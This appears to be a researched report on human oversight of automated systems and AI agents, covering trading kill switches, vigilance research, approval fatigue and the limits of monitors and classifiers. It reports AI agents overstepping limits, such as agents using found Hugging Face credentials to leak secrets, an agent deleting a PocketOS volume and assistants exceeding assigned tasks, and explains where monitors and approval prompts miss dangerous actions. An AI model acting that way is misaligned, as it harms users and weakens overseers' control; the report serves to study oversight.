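In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

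Exchanges also pause trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges phased in the current system for individual shares from April 2013. Trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index halts the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day.

Even a very short pause can seem to help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Selling eased and buyers returned during the pause, although five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

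Other pauses have gone badly. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of these were funds that hold shares, and traders had difficulty pricing a fund while some of its shares were not trading. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped again.

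It is hard to tell from such episodes whether pauses help on average, because pauses happen only in turmoil and nobody can observe what prices would have done without them. The Chinese case does show that a stop can change the behaviour of people who expect it. The argument for blocking a single faulty program is stronger, since its owner rarely gains by letting it continue. A price trigger may also miss such a program. Knight bought or sold 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC counted 37 of them in which the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did most of the trading. A limit on Knight's own positions would have covered all 154.

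### OpenAI's two half-hours

OpenAI described a procedure for handling suspicious activity after the Hugging Face break-in. First, monitoring programs examine a model's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. In the second step, staff should pause the activity unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes.

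OpenAI's responders do not have to find the cause of a problem before they stop a test. Knight had no such rule, and its technologists kept the router running while they were in doubt.

If both steps take their full time, an hour passes between the alert and the decision to pause, although a page for a severe alert may well arrive sooner. That hour excludes any delay between the first sign of danger and the monitor's alert, as well as the time the pause takes to take effect. OpenAI publishes no figure for the whole interval from first sign to safe state. Notification within 30 minutes is a goal, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets it.

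Whether a one-hour response is fast enough depends on which sign the monitor catches. In July, about 19 hours passed between an agent's discovery of 14 working Hugging Face credentials and the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server, which is ample time for a one-hour procedure. But once an agent had uploaded the file that caused the leak, the secrets came out within three minutes. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgment in hindsight, and it does not establish what the team would have decided.

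OpenAI is working on two kinds of automation, which would shorten different parts of the time budget. The first would end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. This would limit the longest delays, although OpenAI does not say how long the system would wait. If the agent that Ben watches stopped after eight minutes without an answer, his lost phone would no longer lead to a disaster, and on all other days he would still make the decision. The second, a fully autonomous shutdown, would remove the time a person needs to judge the situation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), that is the company's end goal for severe problems, but for now the process still depends on people.

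### When the automatic stop is wrong

The main argument for automatic stops is that a person may be too slow to intervene. Drivers need almost three seconds on average to respond to a loud warning about a danger they can see on the road. A developer who has to read a command, work out what it would delete and find the stop button will need longer, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds in total. In such cases, the alternatives to an automatic stop are requiring a person to approve the action before it runs or having no effective stop.

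But an automatic stop can fail by monitoring the wrong thing. Knight's router had a control that kept order prices within 9.5 per cent of the best market price. It could not catch errors that moved the price by less, and it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders that caused the loss. Something harmless can also trigger an automatic stop, and the stop itself can be dangerous, as when a car halts in the fast lane of a motorway.

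These are good reasons to choose the trigger carefully and to keep a person available for what it misses. They are weaker reasons to give that person the whole job, because the program's poor judgment doesn't make hers any faster. The two can share the work if the program only holds payments while the person checks them. At the company with instant payments, the program could hold any further payments once the agent has sent ten to accounts it has never paid before. The hold would start after 20 seconds, with £20,000 already sent, and the overseer could then take her three and a half minutes, or an hour, to find out whether the invoices are genuine. If they are genuine, the hold would only delay the suppliers' money a little.

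This works because a held payment does no harm while it waits. A car in traffic has no equally safe way to wait, so its designers have to give it one, for example by having it pull over before it stops. Where that is impossible, shortening the warning or keeping the driver more alert will not leave enough time to act, and the designers have to make the system slower or restrict where it may operate.

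## How well do people notice failures in automation they are watching?

Many of the drivers in the takeover experiments got a warning before they had to act, but an overseer watching an AI agent's log often gets none. She has to spot one dangerous line among hundreds of harmless ones, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, using radar displays, X-ray images and flight simulators. People are bad at it, even when they are well trained and have good reason to pay attention.

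### The first half-hour

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more often they missed blips. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press), accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

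Later researchers found the same fall, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of it usually happens within 15 minutes, and it is complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

The decline does not always mean that people have become worse at telling signals from harmless events. Researchers measure that ability with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Suppose an overseer begins her shift by flagging 80 per cent of dangerous actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later she flags 65 per cent of the dangerous actions and 1.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Her d′ has not changed. She now wants more evidence before she speaks up.

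Many vigilance decrements are of this kind, perhaps because watchers learn how rare the signals are. d′ seems to truly fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or watchers must hold things in memory. Reading an agent's log can involve all three. A line showing the agent opening a file looks harmless unless the overseer remembers that the file has nothing to do with the task.

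The half-hour decline does not occur in every job. In several experiments with complex displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) also cites evidence that the decline may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, where finding a cancer matters to them.

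### When the danger is rare

Mackworth's watchers had to catch a brief movement. People also miss rare things in still images, which they can study before deciding, as a baggage screener does. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did.

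One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a find. Both habits save time when nearly every picture is empty.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a more hopeful explanation, that people doing a repetitive task answer "nothing there" too quickly. In their experiment, letting people correct their last answer easily reduced the misses. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

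Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave expert mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30 per cent in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12 per cent in a set where they were common. The researchers chose the cases for the experiment, so neither figure is the readers' usual miss rate. The gap between the figures is the important result, because the cancers were the same.

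Dangerous actions by an AI agent may be much rarer than one in 100. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of those in fewer than 0.15 per cent. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, an overseer with that lower detection rate would catch about three. A game is a poor guide to the exact detection rate in real oversight, but dangerous actions there can easily be that rare.

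### A machine that usually works

People also watch a machine less closely when it has been working well, which researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test of this with 40 people and a simple flight simulator. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the main experiment in more detail.

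Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The program corrected most malfunctions, and the person had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. For some people the program corrected the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 of the 16 or nine. For the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes.

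In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, the people with the changeable program were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its failures, while detection stayed low among those with the unvarying program. Whether the unvarying program was the better or the worse one made no significant difference. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the program off, so people had to handle every malfunction themselves. Those who had used an unvarying program improved but did not catch up with the others.

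When watching the gauges was people's only task, they caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They became complacent and neglected them only when they had other work to do and the program seemed to be handling the gauges. A developer who writes her own code while an agent runs in another window is in the same position.

The experiment may even overestimate how well a person overseeing an AI agent would notice its failures, because the simulator's program failed at least twice every ten minutes, whereas a good agent may go for days without a serious mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also weaken a system that was more than 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test one.

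### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and one operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

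The operator's job was to take over if the system failed. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, she also had to watch the system's messages on a dashboard screen and mark events for later review. So even a conscientious operator would have looked away from the road at times.

Uber had also removed many of the safeguards that might have made up for an operator's lapse. While the computer drove, the Volvo's own emergency braking and driver-alertness check were off. Uber's system did not perform emergency braking either, because the company wanted to avoid erratic driving, and KQED reported that the system was not designed to alert the operator. Uber had originally put two people in each car but switched to one in October 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

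The operator had probably been streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car recorded her looking away from the road for 34 per cent of the trip. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that she looked away 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

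Investigators estimated that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid her. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, so even an alert operator would have had little time to spare.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and its policy was to spot-check the camera footage, but it could not give investigators any record of when it had checked for phone use. Before the fatal crash, Uber could have used the footage to learn how its operators behaved.

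### Skills that fade

The operator in Tempe presumably knew how to brake. In other jobs, a person who notices a failure may no longer know what to do about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983):

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which are usually the routine ones.
2. The person keeps what is left. She watches the automation and takes over in the cases it cannot handle, which tend to be the hardest.
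3. Those cases require practised skill and a current picture of what the system is doing.
4. People acquire both by doing the routine work, which the automation now does.
5. The better the automation becomes, the less often the person takes over, and the less prepared she is when she has to.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of overseers can hide the problem, because they learned to do the job by hand before it was automated.

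Unused skills fade, so it matters for oversight how quickly this happens and whether the practice people still get is enough to prevent it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out suspected growths, and then used it in some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after, a difference of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

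The fall was large and quick, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the tool, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall lasts. The study measured how well doctors work without AI, which bears on step 4 of Bainbridge's argument, but it did not test whether doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

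Very short periods of automation seem to do no such damage. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to a program for ten minutes and then take it back. Their performance did not suffer significantly afterwards, but ten minutes is probably too short for a skill to fade.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. They also became less familiar with the code they had to review, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix. The position paper adds that companies commonly train AI models on human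 feedback, so careless approvals could be used to train later models.

These findings describe how developers work but don't show how many of an agent's mistakes they miss. A company that relies on developers to catch those mistakes has to measure the miss rate itself.

### Seeding the stream with test cases

Airports already do this for baggage screeners. In many countries they must use threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately notifies her it was a test. In the US, a screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

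Test cases may also help people find real targets by making targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search displays of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0 per cent of the real targets without test cases and 75.6 per cent with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the targets most common in the tests.

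But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, the tests did not help people find a target that never appeared in them. If a company seeds an agent's work with fake database deletions, its overseer may therefore be just as likely as before to miss a forged invoice.

Results from other researchers are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a later study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. Projected threats, according to CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, may not yet look real enough to make screeners expect more threats.

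Making a very rare danger seem common also takes many test cases. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the tests raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. If one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to add about 52 fake dangerous actions to every 1,000 real actions to raise the share to 5 per cent.

A company can estimate an overseer's miss rate by planting a known number of fake dangerous actions in the work she watches. Ordinary work cannot reveal that rate, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous actions she let through. Suppose the company slips 50 fake dangerous commands into an agent's work over a month, with a program that blocks them whatever the overseer does. She misses ten, so her estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 per cent. In the same month she stops eight genuine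 dangerous actions. If she catches those at the same rate, there were probably about ten, including two she missed.

An overseer who catches all 50 failures in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that her miss rate is below 1 per cent, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

If the fake dangers are easier to spot than real ones, or if the overseer recognises them by some quirk of format, the estimate of her miss rate will be too low. The company also has to check a sample of harmless actions to see how often she stops them, since an overseer who stops everything will catch every fake.

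### Motivation, rotation, practice and displays

Telling overseers to try harder is easier than these other measures, and it sometimes works. Wolfe is sceptical, writing in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task, but that signing a pledge to do their best made no difference. In another experiment, they falsely told volunteers that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers, twice as many as most people. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer, while their d′, which measures the ability to tell scans with cancer from those without, did not change significantly.

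Rotation limits the time each person spends watching. Much of the vigilance decrement occurs in the first 15 minutes, so changing watchers every few hours would be too late to prevent it. Watching one screen around the clock would take six people a day if two alternated every half-hour in each eight-hour shift. Each person taking over would also have to learn what the agent had been doing, and might not recognise a step that made no sense given an earlier one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotation for people who oversee agents but reports no measurement of its effect.

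Manual practice is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried about. For example, an accountant could process one batch of invoices a month by hand, and a developer could fix some faults without the agent. In the colonoscopy study, however, the doctors' detection rate fell after the AI tool arrived, even though they still performed hundreds of examinations without it. If the tool caused the fall, that regular practice was not enough to prevent it.

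Displays can make a signal easier to notice. In experiments reviewed by National Academies Press, people detected stronger and longer-lasting signals more reliably, and did better with sight and sound together than with either alone. People also do better when fewer harmless events occur between signals. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to help people find rare targets, including showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before answering.

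This suggests filtering an agent's log to hide routine lines, and giving deletions, payments and the use of new credentials their own sound and place on the screen. The overseer would then judge perhaps 20 lines an hour instead of 2,000. But she would never see a dangerous action that the filter misclassified as routine, so the company should also send some of its test cases through the filter.

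## What happens when a person must approve many actions?

An agent that waits for approval can't continue until its overseer answers, whereas an overseer who watches a log can look away without delaying the work. A busy agent may send hundreds of requests a day. Nearly all are harmless, and people who answer so many begin to give each one less attention. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

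Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the developer before running a command. In auto mode, a language model called a classifier decides instead which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two modes.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

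The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
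| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, which were the ones that needed a second check.

Early in a session the testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5 per cent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

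Fatigue within a session also cannot explain the 17 per cent, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their own work, or they may not have understood what the commands would do, and a rest break would not help with either problem.

### What users do on their own projects

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a 2026 paper on security incidents at AI companies, points out that a high approval rate does not demonstrate informed oversight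 either.

Many people choose settings that reduce or remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from earlier Anthropic data, that even new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions.

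Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Sixty-four per cent said that they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among everyone else. It was higher among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who had not (43 per cent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

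Approval prompts sometimes lack the information a person needs to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not convey what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Because the sample includes only cases where files were damaged, it cannot show how often approval fails.

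### Plans and single steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of the permission prompts.

People evidently read the plans. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, while the developer is still thinking about the task, and it affects the result she wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts her later with a line of code. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests another reason, which is that plans show the mistakes developers are already looking for. Developers mostly step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65 per cent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command.

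That also limits what we can conclude about safety from the 39 per cent. People often reject a plan just because they want the task done differently, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Nor did it plant a dangerous step in a plan to see whether people would notice. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a problem in the staging environment would have looked reasonable. The agent decided to delete the volume only later, when a credential failed.

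Approving a plan is therefore a good way to check the agent's purpose, but it can control the agent's actions only if something enforces the plan. The agent's credentials could cover only the systems named in the plan, and the agent could be required to ask again before any deletion, payment or publication that the plan did not mention. A developer would then answer perhaps three questions during a task instead of eighty, each about a departure from the plan she had read.

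### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It built the classifier that outperformed the testers, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its customers. In October it said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands or report a false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in the experiment, so readers can't compare how often each blocked safe commands.

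The testers were not working on their own projects, the environment existed only for the study, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer might sensibly approve the deletion of a database in a practice environment and refuse it at work. The testers may also have assumed that a research vendor would not let them do real damage. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A command swapped in from outside the task may also be easier to spot than one that fits it.

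Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, the extra harmless sessions would lower that group's percentage.

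The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading the prompts and that auto mode is better than constant approval, but he points out that the classifier missed 11 per cent. He also wants more independent confirmation of the same announcement's claim that auto mode withstood every attack in a test with hidden malicious instructions.

People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task.

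The gap between 59.6 and 13.6 per cent has several possible causes. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon learned not to trust the assistant, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. The two experiments also measured different things, because accepting a lounge pass is more a matter of taste than approving a destructive command. The 13.6 per cent figure therefore does not establish how often developers catch dangerous commands on systems they depend on. It is much more certain that many developers approve routine prompts with little reading, since the settings data and their own accounts agree.

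### When there are more requests than minutes

Suppose a company's agents send one reviewer 600 requests during a 480-minute working day, and she needs one minute to judge each properly. She would need 600 minutes, 25 per cent more than she has even without breaks.

If she spends the full minute on each request, a queue forms. At the end of the first day 120 requests are waiting, and after five days there are 600. The next request then waits one and a quarter working days, while the agent that sent it does nothing.

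Queues form well before the reviewer reaches her limit, because requests come in bursts. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and review times that vary around an average,

average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the day in which the reviewer is busy. With 432 requests a day, ρ is 0.9 and a request waits nine minutes on average. With 456, it waits 19 minutes. A company that hires just enough reviewers for its average workload will still have many idle agents and impatient developers.

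If she clears the queue by reading faster, she checks each request less carefully. She has 48 seconds for each one, or 36 if meetings and breaks take two hours. Reading faster is probably the most tempting choice, because the records will look perfect.

She could also spend a full minute on each of 480 requests and let the other 120 through unread. If the 480 are chosen at random and she catches 80 per cent of the dangerous requests she reads, she will catch 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of all the dangerous requests on average. Reading all 600 at 48 seconds each is better only if she still catches more than 64 per cent. Reading the riskiest 480 should work better than choosing at random, if the company can identify them.

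Hiring a second reviewer would solve the problem at this company, but agents are easier to add than reviewers. If more agents made ten times as many requests, reviewing those requests would fully occupy 13 people.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions get through when she reviews all 125 actions in the test set, but 42 per cent get through when a filter sends her only 64 per cent of the actions. The pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, which he does not claim to have measured in people,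 so the exact percentages mean little. Still, any reviewer whose attention runs out will reach a point where asking her about another harmless action makes the system less safe.

At the AI laboratories, people now review only a small fraction of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about their internal agents. Automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other programs filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in 1,000, people see at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

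Spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Fifty reviewers may be enough if the filters reliably pick the worst cases. But the filters would then do almost all of the oversight, and someone would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts they discarded.

### Drug alerts, insurance claims and air strikes

Clinicians have a long record of dismissing prompts. Prescribing software warns them when an order looks dangerous, perhaps because of an allergy or a clash with another drug, but they can override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

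Clinicians were right to override many of these alerts. In a 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, clinicians overrode about 53 per cent of the alerts, and the researchers judged about 53 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts (0.53 × 0.47). The share of overrides judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert, from 92 per cent for patient allergies to only 12 per cent for advice about patients with poor kidney function.

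A hospital that looked only at how often staff dismissed each alert might have removed both the kidney and the allergy alerts. Many of the allergy alerts could have been removed, but the kidney alerts needed a better design. A company deciding which of its agent's prompts to drop has the same problem, and needs somebody to check a sample of the approvals of each type.

Reviewers can also approve actions so quickly that the speed alone shows they are not considering each case. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the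 system did not use AI, was meant to speed up payments, and could not deny anyone care because the review came after the treatment, but these points do not explain how a doctor could consider a claim in 1.2 seconds.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these officers, a person typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either account.

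At 20 seconds a case, one person could approve 1,440 cases in a 480-minute day. At 1.2 seconds, she could approve 24,000. An auditor can calculate the average time per case from the number of decisions a person made and the time she worked, without access to the files. This average can show that she had no time to judge the cases, though it can't prove that she judged them well. If managers also set targets for agreeing with the machine, she may have no reason to take longer.

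### What each remedy gives up

The quickest way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people approve a type of action permanently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such rules silently widen what the agent may do. Someone who allows all Python programs in order to run one test has also allowed any later Python program, including one that deletes her files. Some tools could also learn a rule from the user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

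Yan asked a third group to set their rules in advance, while they were fresh, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. They blocked about 40 per cent of it, a smaller share than the people who had approved every action one by one, yet they felt no less in control.

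Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, avoids both approval prompts and rules. But someone has to configure the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A configuration mistake could expose everything the developer thought was out of reach.

Grouping requests saves the reviewer from switching back and forth, and it can help her see a pattern she would miss in single requests. Forty new suppliers in one payment run look stranger together than one at a time. The danger is that one click then approves all forty payments. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches. A group should contain requests of the same kind, and the reviewer must be able to remove one item without rejecting the rest.

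Automatic filtering saves the most time. If a program decides 540 of the 600 requests, the reviewer has eight minutes for each of the remaining 60. As with a filtered log, however, the reviewer doesn't see anything the program wrongly passes. In Anthropic's own March test, its classifier let through 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

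A filter stops more dangerous actions if it blocks suspicious ones than if it asks a person about them. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The participants still approved 46 per cent of the overreach. If a filter catches a share f of the dangerous actions and the person refuses a share h of those she is asked about, together they stop f × h. With f at 0.89 and h at 0.54, that is 48 per cent. A filter that blocks the actions it catches would stop 89 per cent, but every false alarm would also block harmless work.

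When the classifier in auto mode flags an action, it usually blocks the action instead of asking a person. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, and if nobody is available, the program ends. A needless refusal therefore usually leads to one retry instead of a lost session. But if the agent's second attempt is harmful in a way the classifier does not recognise, no person is asked to review it.

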